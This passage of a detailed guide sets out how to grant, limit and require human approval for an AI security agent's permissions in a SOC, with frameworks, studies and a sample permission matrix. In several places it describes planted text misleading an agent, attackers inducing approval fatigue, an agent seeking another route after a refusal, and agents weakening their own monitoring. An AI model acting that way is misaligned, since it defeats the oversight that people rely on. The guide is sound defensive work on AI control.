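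The starter policy has two problems for a security agent. One of the 14 labels covers actions that are irreversible or costly to reverse, but it has no default outcome. Another label, for inputs that "may be manipulated or untrusted", denies the action by default. A security agent's inputs are always untrusted, so applying this label literally would block every action the agent proposed. A team could apply it only when it finds signs of tampering, but the protection would then depend on noticing those signs.

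If an agent applies the labels, planted text could cause it to leave one off, and the misled agent may still be completely certain of its reasoning. Labels that ordinary code can compute, such as the number of mailboxes affected, are safer. Kapoor is building a product that enforces the framework and so has an interest in its adoption.

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

The Security Autonomy Matrix, published in 2026 by security practitioner Lenny Zeltser, is a table in which an organisation records how independently an AI agent may act in each security workflow. The sample rows are invented, and Zeltser credits many of the ideas to earlier work, but the definitions are more exact than those in the other frameworks.

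Zeltser sorts actions into five classes called Read, Write, Send, Spend and Delete. Send means communicating with anyone outside the team that runs the agent, and Spend means committing money, credits or cloud capacity. Each class then gets one of five levels:

- L0: a person does all the work.
- L1: the agent recommends or drafts, and a person acts.
- L2: the agent acts, but a person approves each action first.
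- L3: the agent acts alone within set limits, and a person handles the exceptions.
- L4: the agent acts alone, and a person reviews its work afterwards.

One agent can therefore read tickets at L4 while a person approves everything it deletes.

To tell a Write from a Delete, a team lists every change an action makes in the tool. The action is a Write if the agent could reverse all of those changes in the same tool, using rights it already has and without a saved copy. Otherwise, it is a Delete. Isolating a computer and disabling an account are usually Writes. Purging mail is a Delete even if the mail system keeps a copy for 30 days, because the copy is a safeguard that someone could remove. This matches the separation of inherent and residual ratings.

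An action's class can change with the product. According to UTMStack's *Built-in Action Templates*, isolating a host in this security monitoring product switches off all the host's network adapters. Under Zeltser's test, that isolation is a Delete, because the computer also loses contact with UTMStack and someone needs physical or separate access to reconnect it.

The test also classifies some actions oddly. In the worked isolation row, the agent could isolate computers but not release them, so isolation would count as a Delete. Adding the release permission would make it a Write, even though an attacker could then have the agent reconnect a compromised computer. Teams may well face this choice, since tools such as the one described in Triage Warden's *Host Actions* list isolation and release as separate actions. Granting somebody a permission is also a Write because the agent can withdraw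 it later, even if that person did harm in the meantime. Zeltser has teams note such harm in a separate column. The class depends on how easily the agent could undo an action, so it can't replace a harm rating.

An agent can earn a higher level by performing well. In the sample row for isolation, an analyst approves each isolation at first. After a quarter of accurate isolations, the company may let the agent isolate up to five workstations per incident without approval for high-confidence detections.

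A quarter is a short trial. Suppose the agent isolates 40 computers in that time and is right about all of them. An agent that was wrong 7 per cent of the time would still have roughly a 5 per cent chance of such a record:

0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05

The record also comes from ordinary use, so it doesn't predict how the agent would behave under attack. The limit on workstations is better protection because it applies both in ordinary use and under attack, although an attacker who created 20 incidents could still get 100 workstations isolated. For agents that read untrusted content, Zeltser recommends keeping actions that could do serious harm at L2 or below, or tightening the limits.

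Rob Fuller's Standing Authority Matrix, which Fuller and Zeltser regard as an independent parallel effort, has only two outcomes. An action can run at machine speed if it is small and reversible and has a named approver and a documented rollback procedure. Otherwise it waits for a person. Fuller's version is easier to apply during an incident, but a tool can't enforce "small" until it is defined numerically.

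### What the six agencies recommend

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies has more official standing than the practitioners' frameworks, though it is only advisory. The agencies are also more cautious, recommending agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A SOC that followed this literally would rule out most response actions.

Yet the same document has detailed advice on high-stakes actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to go further. They recommend that a person approve any high-impact action before an agent carries it out. Their examples include resetting systems, sending traffic out of the network and deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

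The agencies suggest approval by several agents for moderate stakes, and want a person's approval as well for high stakes. Agreement between agents is weak protection if they all read the same planted text, particularly if they run on the same model. A second agent would be more useful if it saw only the proposed action and the company's policy.

The agencies recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A team can safely use likelihood to decide which rows to deal with first, but not to lower a severity rating.

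Their firmest advice is that organisations should prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and that delegation between agents should have an expiry time and a record of who granted what. Later US guidance concentrates on agents that have already misbehaved. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports on ten voluntary practices from NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency for handling such incidents.

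### Two working policies

Two documents set out such rules for particular tools. AiSOC's *L0–L4 Automation Maturity*, the documentation for a SOC automation product, gives each type of action a fixed blast-radius rating. Each customer chooses a tier, which determines the ratings at which the agent can act without approval.

AiSOC rates isolating a host and disabling a user as HIGH. These actions run automatically only at the top tier, L4, and only if the customer has listed them in advance. The listing can restrict the targets, for example to workstations with a certain tag. Everything else rated HIGH waits for a person. According to AiSOC, most customers operate at L2, where the agent can quarantine a file by itself but not block a domain.

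AiSOC and Zeltser define the same labels differently. At L2, Zeltser requires approval for every action, while AiSOC lets some actions run without it. A manager should therefore check which definition applies before approving "L2" for a new product.

AiSOC's ratings measure disruption to systems better than less visible harm. Searching the log platform has the lowest rating, MINIMAL. Synchronising a detection rule is rated MEDIUM, so an agent at L3 can do it unprompted, although a bad rule could hide an attack. AiSOC also checks an override called force_auto before the tier and the list. With this setting alone, a customer can let the agent isolate hosts without approval even at L0, although AiSOC logs each use.

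*Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, a runbook for AI agents and SOAR playbooks, sets conditions for each case instead. Before isolating a computer, the agent needs a high-confidence EDR alert and a file that more than ten sources in Google's threat intelligence service flag as malicious. The computer must not be on a list of critical servers, and a person must approve the isolation if the computer is in production use or has high value. Afterwards, the agent checks that the isolation worked by trying to connect to the computer from a test machine.

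The runbook also has a condition about addresses the computer has contacted, which it joins to the others with "AND/OR". A human reader might never notice that this is ambiguous, but someone would have to decide what it means before software could enforce it.

The agent can disable an account only when there are several high-confidence alerts and the user's behaviour differs from their normal pattern. These signals are harder to fake than a series of failed sign-ins, because an attacker would usually need to get into the account or onto the user's computer. The agent cannot automatically disable the listed service accounts, which programs use, and a person must approve disabling an administrator's account.

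### Three actions under each approach

Suppose a company has complete evidence that a receptionist's laptop is infected, that a thief has an ordinary employee's password, and that a phishing message has reached 400 mailboxes. The agent proposes to isolate the laptop, disable the account and permanently delete the message. The table applies each approach to these actions, including some that the approach's original description does not cover.

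| Approach | Isolate the laptop | Disable the account | Purge the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | Automatic | Automatic | With oversight, if a wrong deletion would be costly |
| Kapoor | Allow | Allow | Approval, or denial under a legal hold |
| Security Autonomy Matrix | Approval at first, later automatic within limits | Approval at first, later automatic within limits | Approval |
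| Standing Authority Matrix | Automatic, with a documented rollback | Automatic, with a documented rollback | Approval |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Approval if the organisation rates it high-impact | Approval if the organisation rates it high-impact | Approval if the mail includes critical records |
| AiSOC | Approval, unless listed at L4 | Approval, unless listed at L4 | No rule |
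| *Automated Response Playbook Criteria* | Automatic if the threat data support it | Automatic if the alerts and behaviour support it | No automatic purge |

The approaches nearly agree about purging mail, but Kapoor's worked example of a bulk purge reaches approval despite listing a legal hold among its risks, while the starter policy would deny that purge unless someone made an exception. The runbook has no criteria for purging mail, and it requires written criteria before anyone deploys a new automated playbook.

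AiSOC, Kapoor and the runbook disagree more about isolation and disabling. AiSOC requires approval because someone could use the same action on a server or an executive. Kapoor and the runbook allow it because this target is a receptionist's laptop.

Their answers are closer if the target is a server that handles sign-ins. Kapoor and Zeltser's sample row would then both require approval, and the runbook would rule out automatic isolation, because its list of critical servers is meant to include domain controllers. All three depend on the system knowing what the target is. Security Boulevard's *Agentic AI in the SOC* describes a hypothetical agent that disables what looks like a compromised administrator's account. The account actually belongs to a program that connects two systems, and the company's revenue depends on it. Disabling it would cause an outage even if the alert were correct.

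Product limits can change the answer too. In Trend Micro's Vision One, the action that disables a user doesn't work on accounts with the Microsoft Entra ID administrator role, so an agent relying on that action could not lock out those administrators, whatever it read. The exemption would not protect an ordinary service account like the one in the example. A company that also uses Active Directory with this action should test whether the action can disable administrators there.

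### One rating, or a fresh judgement each time

AiSOC's fixed ratings conflict with the runbook's use of conditions. The argument for judging each action in context is that the same permission can be harmless on a laptop and ruinous on a server. A check made when the agent calls the tool can also use facts that nobody had when they wrote the ratings table.

The agencies give an invented example of what goes wrong without such checks. A company sets up an agent to sort customer support tickets and grants it broad access at start-up. That access is reasonable at first, but it becomes dangerous when an attacker compromises a scheduling component that the agent uses. Because the agent still relies on the access decision from start-up, the attacker can reach account functions that should have required a new check each time.

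The case for a fixed rating is that an attacker can create the context an agent checks. Suppose an intruder wants a computer taken offline and runs well-known ransomware on it. The EDR software correctly raises a high-confidence alert, the threat intelligence service correctly identifies the file, and the agent isolates the computer as the intruder intended.

A contextual check also has to work every time. Suppose it stops 95 per cent of harmful calls and an attacker makes 20 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

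1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The 64 per cent figure is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent when an attacker learns from failures. A cap of five isolations an hour applies no matter how many times the attacker tries.

A company can use both methods if it lets the context make a decision stricter but never looser. With the decisions ordered from grant to approval to never grant, the rule for each call is:

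decision on the call = the stricter of (the row's decision, the contextual decision)

Planted text might then cause the system to ask a person for approval unnecessarily, but it could not make the system skip an approval that the row requires.

A company can split a vendor's broad permission into narrower ones, which keeps this rule from being too rigid. For example, "isolate any computer" and "isolate computers listed as ordinary workstations" can have separate rows, provided the tool enforces the difference and the agent can't edit the list. The company can then grant the narrower permission and require approval for the rest. Most of the context that Kapoor and the runbook use to allow an action, such as what a machine does or whether an account is privileged, can be written into a row this way.

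### Rules for granting and approving

Before considering a permission's harm rating, the company should check whether any of the agent's jobs requires it. If none does, the company should leave the permission out, however mild its rating. The benefit side of the Johns Hopkins matrix belongs in this first check, since a benefit can justify considering a permission but can't make its misuse less harmful.

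An agent may hold a permission if the permission's residual rating is Low for confidentiality, integrity and availability, both alone and combined with the agent's other permissions.

An agent may hold the permission to isolate computers if it is limited to five an hour, it can't isolate critical servers, and someone watches for repeated use at night. It probably couldn't hold that permission with UTMStack's isolation method, because a technician might have to visit each isolated computer. An agent may read the mailbox for reported phishing if it can't send what it reads to an outsider.

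**Grant with approval** applies if the residual rating is Moderate or High, the approver can recognise a harmful request from what it shows, and the damage that one approval can allow is limited. A person can check a request to disable an employee's account much more easily than a 300-line script, and an approver who can't tell what the script will do adds delay but little safety. How much approval reduces harm in practice depends on how people behave when they face many such requests.

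If a permission fails either condition, the company should narrow it until it passes or refuse it. For example, permission to wipe any number of devices fails because one mistaken click could erase them all, but permission to wipe one named laptop per request could pass.

A cap alone may not be enough for permission to disable accounts. An attacker limited to five ordinary accounts could disable those of the payroll staff on payday. That harm would be at least Moderate, so the permission needs approval. A company that wants a faster response could instead let the agent revoke an ordinary employee's sessions, since the employee can usually sign in again. Security Boulevard recommends session revocation as a first action to automate. As the Entra lockouts show, it still needs a cap, and someone should check what other rules it triggers.

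Permanent deletion of mail needs approval too. Moving a message to a quarantine that the agent can't empty is a separate permission with a milder worst case. It may still rate above Low, because an attacker could use it to hide a bank's fraud warning. The rating might drop to Low if the mail system told each recipient about the removal and limited how many messages the agent could move.

The Low threshold is a judgement about how much risk to accept, and a company under constant attack might grant some Moderate permissions. In that case the row should name the manager who accepted the risk and give the reason. Otherwise the next reviewer can't tell a deliberate exception from a mistake.

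### What an agent should never hold

Irreversibility is a poor test for refusing a permission outright, though it is the most intuitive one, because it would exclude permissions that are low-impact or necessary. Radiant Security documents a response action that enrols an employee in security training. The software can't undo the enrolment, but the company reasonably rates its impact as Low. Reading is also irreversible once information reaches an outsider, but an agent must read data to investigate.

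The test also misses dangerous permissions. An engineer can restore the old version of a detection rule in seconds, but that doesn't bring back the alerts the changed rule failed to raise. Some irreversible actions, such as wiping a stolen laptop, are sensible when a person approves them one at a time. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to require approval, but it is a reason to refuse the permission only when a single approved request could cause High harm that nobody could repair.

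Whether a permission lets an agent gain further permissions is a better test, because such a permission can make the rest of the matrix untrue. An agent that can assign roles may be able to give itself permission to delete logs, even if the matrix says it can't have it. Requiring approval doesn't reliably prevent this, because the approver may see only a small request to add a credential to an application, and not the later calls that cause the damage.

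This test would block useful work if the company applied it too broadly, however. Resetting a password gives somebody access to an account, but neither the agent nor an attacker gains anything if the new password goes directly to the verified employee. The company should therefore ask whether someone who misled the agent could gain a permission that the matrix withholds.

The procedure for following chains of permissions can check this. Let F be the permissions the agent may use freely, A the ones that need approval, and N the ones the company refuses. Let reach(X) be the complete list the procedure produces when it starts from every permission in X. A sound matrix meets two conditions:

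reach(F) = F

reach(F ∪ A) ∩ N = ∅

The first condition is that nothing the agent can do without approval leads to a permission that should have needed approval. A right to search every mailbox would fail this condition if the agent could find password reset links there and use them. The second condition is that even the approved permissions can't lead to one the company has refused.

These conditions catch indirect routes, but the company still has to decide what belongs in N. Power over the agent's own oversight should go there first, because every residual rating assumes that the safeguards stay in place. If an agent can raise its own cap on isolations, that cap no longer limits the worst case. The same applies to its approval gate settings, action logs, monitors and stop control, and to the break-glass accounts that people would need to recover from its mistakes.

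Approval is a poor safeguard here because one mistaken approval can disable the means of discovering later mistakes. This matters even when no one is attacking the agent, as the two OpenAI agents showed by weakening their own monitoring. AiSOC's force_auto setting would also belong in N, since an agent that could edit it could remove the approval requirement from any HIGH action.

The strongest objection concerns detection rules. Adjusting them is a large part of a SOC's work, and during an attack a team may need a new rule within minutes. Without permission to change rules, the agent can still write a proposed rule and test it on a copy of the logs, and an engineer can then apply it from a separate account. This takes longer, so a company might reasonably let the agent directly apply rules that only add alerts and can't affect the monitoring of the agent. The company could give those rules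 their own row if the log platform can tell them apart from changes that remove or weaken existing alerts.

The agencies' advice on logs fits the same arrangement. A person can review deletion requests even though agents have no write access to logs, as long as the agent can only open a ticket asking for the deletion. The log platform would reject the agent's own attempt to delete records, and a person who agreed with the ticket would delete them using their own credential.

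## When does human approval reduce harm, and what does waiting cost?

An approval gate reduces harm only if the approver rejects harmful requests and answers the others before the delay does more damage than a mistake would. Whether people reject a harmful request depends first on the information it includes.

### What the approver needs to see

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent acted without anyone being asked, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect. One prompt asked permission to run a setup script, which looks routine but allows whatever code the script contains. The collection includes only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often approval prompts prevent damage.

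A SOC approver has the same difficulty with a request to "isolate 10.4.1.7". The invented example below compares an agent's description of a request with what the gate should show.

| | The agent's description | What the gate should show |
|---|---|---|
| Exact target | "The infected workstation" | FIN-SRV-02, the payroll database server |
| Number affected | "One host" | One host, used by 340 people; 14 other hosts already isolated today |
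| Evidence | "Confirmed malware" | The original alert and the EDR software's record of what ran on the host |
| Way to undo it | "Easily reversible" | The on-call engineer can release it from a separate account; the last test took six minutes |

Ordinary code should fill in the right-hand column directly from the security tools and the inventory. If the agent writes the request, text that misled the agent may mislead the approver too.

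Even without an attacker, an agent's summary can leave things out. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, 18 Google security analysts compared summaries of 50 real incidents. They preferred the human-written summary 128 times and the model's 83 times, because the model had omitted important details. An approver who sees only the summary can't easily notice an omission.

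An agent can also cite a true fact that has nothing to do with the case. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a working SOC that handled an alert about a Windows computer. The computer had contacted a harmless website that tells visitors their internet address. Some password-stealing malware uses such sites, so the alert linked to a malware scanner's page about one example as background. Nothing connected that malware to the computer, but the assistant looked it up and drafted a verdict of malicious. The analyst closed the ticket as benign. An approver shown only the scanner's result could have agreed to isolate a healthy computer.

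The gate should also show earlier refusals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. An agent refused permission to isolate a server might ask to block its address at the firewall, which could have much the same effect. If a different analyst receives the second request, they need to know that a colleague refused the first.

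### Forty reasonable approvals

Accurate requests can add up to a disaster even when a human approves each one. Suppose a supplier's software update behaves a little like malware, and the EDR software raises an alert on each computer that installs it. The agent asks to isolate the computers 20 at a time, and each request shows the right targets, genuine alerts and a working way to release the computers. Three analysts share the queue and approve 40 requests in two hours, so 800 computers go offline without anyone having decided to isolate that many.

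The team can release 120 computers an hour, as in the earlier worked row. An approver who considers one request alone would expect a mistake to cost little, because the team could release 20 computers in ten minutes, for a loss of less than 2 host-hours. Forty such estimates add up to about 67 host-hours. If the team discovers the mistake only after two hours, the actual loss is:

(800 × 2 ÷ 2) + (800² ÷ 240) ≈ 3,470 host-hours

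The total is about 50 times larger because all 800 computers wait in the same queue.

Requiring a second approver for large requests would not help, since every request here is small. An attacker who misleads the agent could also have it split a large request into small ones. The gate needs to count every computer the agent has isolated recently, whoever approved it. With a limit of 60 computers, the agent would have to stop after three requests until a manager had looked at the full list. If the manager spotted the pattern immediately, the company would lose about 20 host-hours.

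### How often people catch the agent's mistakes

Microsoft ran a randomised trial of how security analysts use an agent's verdicts. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) asked 167 external analysts to each classify 25 reported emails as malicious or non-malicious. Fifty-six analysts saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, 52 worked without the agent as a control group, and 59 received the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an agent was involved.

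The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two in each queue: a phishing email with a verdict of non-malicious and a safe email with a verdict of malicious. Bono had told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80 per cent of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95 per cent of its non-malicious ones were correct.

| Analyst's mistake | Saw the agent's verdict | Worked without the agent |
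|---|---|---|
| Missed a phishing email that the agent called safe | 46% | 17% |
| Condemned a safe email that the agent called malicious | 54% | 48% |

The first difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the second easily could be. Bono concludes from the second that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. But each analyst saw only one planted email of each kind, so a trial of this size could have missed a real increase of 20 percentage points.

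The 54 per cent figure matters more for an approval gate than the comparison does. A request to isolate a computer or delete a message usually depends on a verdict that something is malicious, and more than half of the analysts agreed with such a verdict when it was wrong. The figure may be higher than it would be in ordinary work, because the control group did almost as badly, which suggests that the planted emails were hard, and because the scoring gave four points for catching a phishing email but only one for clearing a safe email.

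The 46 per cent figure matters for permission to close alerts. If analysts approve each closure after reading the agent's verdict, they may miss many of the attacks that the agent missed. Bono recommends that analysts skip the emails the agent labels safe, since they mostly agree with it. A SOC could instead have someone judge a sample of these emails without seeing the verdict. That would take time and produce more false alarms. The control group wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the safe emails that the agent had judged correctly, compared with 14 per cent for analysts who saw its verdict.

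*It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes a working SOC where the assistant and the analysts reached opposite verdicts on seven tickets, all of which the assistant had drafted as malicious and the analysts closed as benign. Only one of these drafts was a clear error, and the other six tickets could have gone either way. It is encouraging that the analysts evidently felt free to overrule the assistant. But the count leaves out any mistakes the analysts also missed, so we can't tell from it how many went uncaught.

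### Approval fatigue

People who see too many requests may start accepting them without reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the agent vendors Anthropic and Perplexity have called it a core weakness of approval prompts. It also describes Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. For example, an attacker might trigger 200 trivial alerts in a SOC before the one that matters.

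Measurements suggest that people often approve actions that go beyond an agent's task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents sometimes proposed such actions. Participants in the human-in-the-loop condition approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they were prompted about, or 40 per cent. Participants who had written their own permission rules beforehand approved 67 per cent, but the two rates are not directly comparable because this second group saw only the actions that their rules had sent to a prompt.

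Those figures show poor checking, but the evidence that people check less carefully as they tire is weaker. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they became less careful over time. They accepted prompts they recognised without much thought, and did not always check them when short of time. These are self-reports from software practitioners rather than SOC analysts, but they still give a company reason to doubt a long record of approvals, which may reflect habit as much as trust. A company that wants to remove an approval requirement because analysts always say yes should first check whether they were reading the requests.

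*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. It compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets hundreds, nearly all harmless, and has stopped reading by the time a malicious one arrives. The argument is not based on field measurements, but it gives a company a safety reason to let an agent use harmless permissions without approval, because each unnecessary request leaves the reviewer less attention for dangerous ones. Microsoft has similarly argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person for review.

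A SOC can check whether its approvers are still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether people disagree with an agent less often over time. A falling rate could also mean that the agent has improved, so it helps to plant mistakes, as Bono did. The team could occasionally send analysts a fake request to isolate a sign-in server, with the gate set to discard it even if they approve. If analysts approve several of these, the team should not rely on their approval when setting the residual rating.

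### How fast intrusions spread

The evidence so far favours fewer and better approval requests, but even a careful approver takes time. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal groups took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move from first getting in to another system, a period known as breakout time. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), which covers the year to June 2026, describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The group used the victim's cloud applications, so it didn't need to move to another computer.

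CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and its figures come from the intrusions it sees. They may still overstate the time an approver has, because they are measured from when the intruder gets in. If the alert takes ten minutes to appear and the agent investigates for another ten, an approver facing an average intruder has nine minutes left.

Attackers now use agents too. Otto (2026), in *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools*, reports that attackers using an AI tool called ARTEX went from targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. The FBI did not say how common this was. The three hours include the time the attackers spent getting in, unlike the 29 minutes.

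On 30 November 2026, CISA, the US cyber security agency, warned about tools of this kind in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), after responding to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. Among other measures, CISA asks organisations to "designate authorized users to perform preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident, but it does not tell them to hand those actions to AI agents.

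The FBI similarly combines speed with human control in its advice. It recommends that organisations decide in advance who can act in an emergency and require a person's approval for important decisions by AI tools (gHale, 2026, *As Threats Evolve, FBI Helps Operators Keep Pace*). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has a more ambitious vision, as described by Futurescot, of defensive agents that detect and contain breaches at machine speed, but this is a hope for the future rather than current advice.

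Much of the delay comes from working out what is safe to disconnect. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) quotes Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos on the person who gets an alert at 2 a.m. at a small water utility. That person may have to work out which systems they can cut off without interrupting the water supply. A company that works this out in advance saves time whether a person or an agent isolates the systems.

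### A wrong isolation against a late one

An agent that acts without waiting for approval will isolate some healthy computers. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an incident response agent on 475 real attacks and 319 harmless cases. The agent missed only 14 attacks but raised false alarms on 85 harmless cases (27 per cent). *SIR-Bench* estimates that human analysts do about as badly on harmless cases. The agent did worst on harmless password-guessing alerts, raising false alarms on 39 per cent of them, so its verdicts on these alerts are a poor basis for disabling accounts automatically.

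Most alerts in a SOC are harmless, so an agent's false alarms can outnumber the attacks it catches. Suppose 100 alerts concern 100 different machines, ten of which are infected. At the error rates in *SIR-Bench*, an agent would propose isolating about ten infected machines and 24 healthy ones.

All the other figures in this calculation are invented. An approver answers after 30 minutes, rejects half of the wrong proposals, and accepts all the right ones. The table compares the results for ordinary laptops and for servers that process orders.

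| | Laptops | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one wrong isolation | £50 | £30,000 |
| Cost of isolating one infected machine 30 minutes late | £2,000 | £10,000 |
| Total if the agent acts at once (24 wrong isolations) | £1,200 | £720,000 |
| Total if it waits (12 wrong isolations and ten late ones) | £20,600 | £460,000 |

Acting at once is cheaper for the laptops, and waiting is cheaper for the servers. In general, the agent should act at once when:

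wrong actions the approver would stop × cost of each < right actions delayed × cost of each delay

For the laptops, approval prevents 12 wrong isolations that would have cost £600 in total, while the delays cost £20,000. The cost of a late isolation is the hardest figure to estimate. The £2,000 used here could represent a 4 per cent chance that the infection spreads during the half hour and causes £50,000 of damage. But acting at once would still be cheaper if a late isolation cost only £100.

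A faster approver reduces the harm from delay. If that harm is proportional to the wait, requiring approval for a laptop is worthwhile only when the approver answers in under a minute. Approval for the servers is already worthwhile, and a faster answer makes it more so.

### When the agent should act first

The calculation covers ordinary use, in which some of the agent's proposals are right. An action should run without approval only if the worst harm an attacker could do with it is also small.

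An agent might have permission to isolate up to five ordinary workstations an hour, but no critical servers. The tool ends each isolation after 30 minutes unless a person extends it. An attacker who used this permission for a 12-hour night could make the agent isolate 60 computers for half an hour each, a loss of 30 host-hours. In the earlier example, the same attack without automatic expiry caused a loss of about 400 host-hours, because the computers stayed offline until someone released them.

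Under this arrangement, a person still decides, but only after the agent has acted. The approver has the same half hour to read the evidence, and the intruder can't use the isolated laptop in the meantime. The Australian Signals Directorate wants organisations to be able to review AI-driven actions and reverse them where necessary. The isolation also ends when its time limit expires, even if nobody can sign in to lift it.

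Automatic expiry is risky when nobody is watching, because an infected laptop rejoins the network after 30 minutes and the intruder can carry on. An office with no night staff could let isolations that begin after hours last until morning, when people need their laptops again. A hospital needs its computers overnight, so it would need someone on call instead.

Expiry times help little with actions such as sending data to an outsider or switching off a detection rule, because ending these actions doesn't undo the harm.

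For a critical server, approval remains worth the wait, and the company can shorten the wait by naming an approver for every hour of the week, listing what depends on each server, and testing the isolation and release beforehand. While the approver decides, the agent might block the server's connection to one suspicious outside address for 30 minutes, if that narrower permission is separately rated Low. If nobody answers, the request should go to a second named person, and lapse if that person doesn't answer either. If silence counted as approval, an attacker could wait until everyone was asleep.

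## What does a finished matrix look like?

The matrix below is for an invented company with 5,000 staff and 6,000 endpoints (laptops, desktops and servers). The company uses Microsoft products throughout, with Defender for Endpoint as its EDR software, Sentinel as its SIEM, Entra ID for identity and Exchange Online for email. The permission names are real, but the ratings are illustrative judgements about this company, and another competent team could defend different ones.

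### What the agent is for

The company wants an agent for triage (working out whether an alert is a real attack) and first containment (limiting the damage until a person takes over). For triage, the agent needs to search logs, read mail that staff report as suspicious, and write notes on alerts. For containment, it needs to isolate computers, quarantine files, block addresses, end sessions, disable accounts, and remove phishing mail.

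It doesn't need to reset passwords, tune detection rules or assign roles. The matrix still has rows for these permissions because somebody will probably ask for them later and a vendor's bundle may include them.

Microsoft's permissions come in two kinds. Permissions with dotted names, such as Machine.Isolate, attach to an application. Most have a form that works without a signed-in user, usually across the whole company. Permissions named in ordinary words, such as "Detection tuning", belong to roles that an administrator assigns to user accounts.

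Neither kind can express a limit such as "five workstations an hour", so the company runs a small gateway program between the agent and Microsoft's services. The gateway holds the credentials, and the agent can request only particular operations from it. The agent can't change the gateway, so the gateway's limits count towards the residual ratings.

The agent also can't send data outside the company. It can't open web pages, send mail or upload files. It can ask an outside service about an address or file only if that item appeared in the original alert, so planted text can't make it leak data by looking up an invented web address with the data hidden in it.

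### The sample matrix

| Permission | Worst confidentiality harm | Worst integrity harm | Worst availability harm | Inherent | Safeguards | Residual | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs: ThreatHunting.Read.All | High: a password logged by accident opens an administrator's account | High, by the same route | High, by the same route | High | Only the logs that triage needs; no way to send results out | Low | Grant |
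| Update alerts: SecurityAlert.ReadWrite.All | High: a theft continues behind a closed alert | High: tampering continues | High: ransomware spreads | High | Notes carry the agent's name; one low-severity alert per closing request | Low for notes, Moderate for closing | Grant notes; closing needs approval |
| Isolate and release computers: Machine.Isolate | High: theft resumes from a released computer | High: released malware alters records | High: sign-in and payment servers go offline | High | Five ordinary workstations an hour, 30 minutes each; one server per request | Low for workstations, High for servers | Grant for workstations; servers need approval; never release |
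| Run scripts and fetch files: Machine.LiveResponse | High: copies the directory's password data | High: alters any file | High: wipes servers | High | None that limits a script enough | High | Never grant |
| Quarantine files: Machine.StopAndQuarantine | None directly | Moderate: stops a program while it is saving | High: removes the company's own ordering program | High | Five files an hour, ordinary workstations only; skips files found on more than ten computers | Low | Grant |
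| Block or allow files and addresses: Ti.ReadWrite.All | High: allows a program that steals data | High: allows malware that alters records | High: blocks a service that everyone needs | High | New blocks only, one per request, ending after 24 hours | Moderate | Blocks need approval; never add allowed items |
| Exclude folders: probably Core security settings (manage) | High: a theft goes unexamined | High: tampering goes unexamined | High: ransomware goes unexamined | High | None that the company trusts | High | Never grant |
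| Change detection rules: Detection tuning (manage) | High: a theft raises no alert | High: tampering raises no alert | High: ransomware raises no alert | High | None that the company trusts | High | Never grant |
| Revoke sessions: User.RevokeSessions.All | None | Low: unsaved work is lost | High: repeated use keeps everyone signed out | High | Ten ordinary staff an hour, once a day each | Low | Grant |
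| Disable and enable accounts: User.EnableDisableAccount.All | High: reopens a former administrator's account | High, by the same route | High: locks out staff and administrators | High | Disabling only; one ordinary account per request | Moderate | Grant with approval |
| Reset passwords: User-PasswordProfile.ReadWrite.All | High: an attacker signs in as an administrator | High, by the same route | High, by the same route | High | None that the company trusts | High | Never grant |
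| Read reported mail: Email & collaboration content: Emails associated with alerts (read) | High: exposes a working password reset link | High: the attacker changes records in that account | Moderate: the owner loses the account | High | No way to send results out or open links | Low | Grant |
| Purge mail: SecurityAnalyzedMessage.ReadWrite.All | Moderate: shows who writes to whom | High: destroys the only copy of a contract | High: removes customers' orders from every mailbox | High | Recoverable deletion only; one message per request; legal hold check | Moderate | Grant with approval |
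| Edit sign-in policies: Policy.ReadWrite.ConditionalAccess | High: removes the extra checks that stop stolen passwords | High, by the same route | High: refuses every sign-in | High | None that limits it enough | High | Never grant |
| Assign roles: RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory | High: makes an attacker an administrator | High, by the same route | High, by the same route | High | None that limits it enough | High | Never grant |

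Every row is High before safeguards. Seven of the permission names end in "All", and a permission that covers every account or message usually includes a few that could do severe damage. The company therefore can't use the inherent column to rank these rows, but can use it to see the risk it would face if a safeguard failed. For example, if someone switched off the gateway's limit on revoking sessions, that row would return to High.

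Even permission to read reported mail is rated High, because a reported message may contain a password reset link that still works when the agent reads it. An attacker can cause an application to send a reset message, and staff often report unexpected ones as phishing. Microsoft limits this permission to messages that users reported as malware, phishing or junk, so it is much narrower than the alternative, MailboxItem.Read.All, which opens everybody's mailbox.

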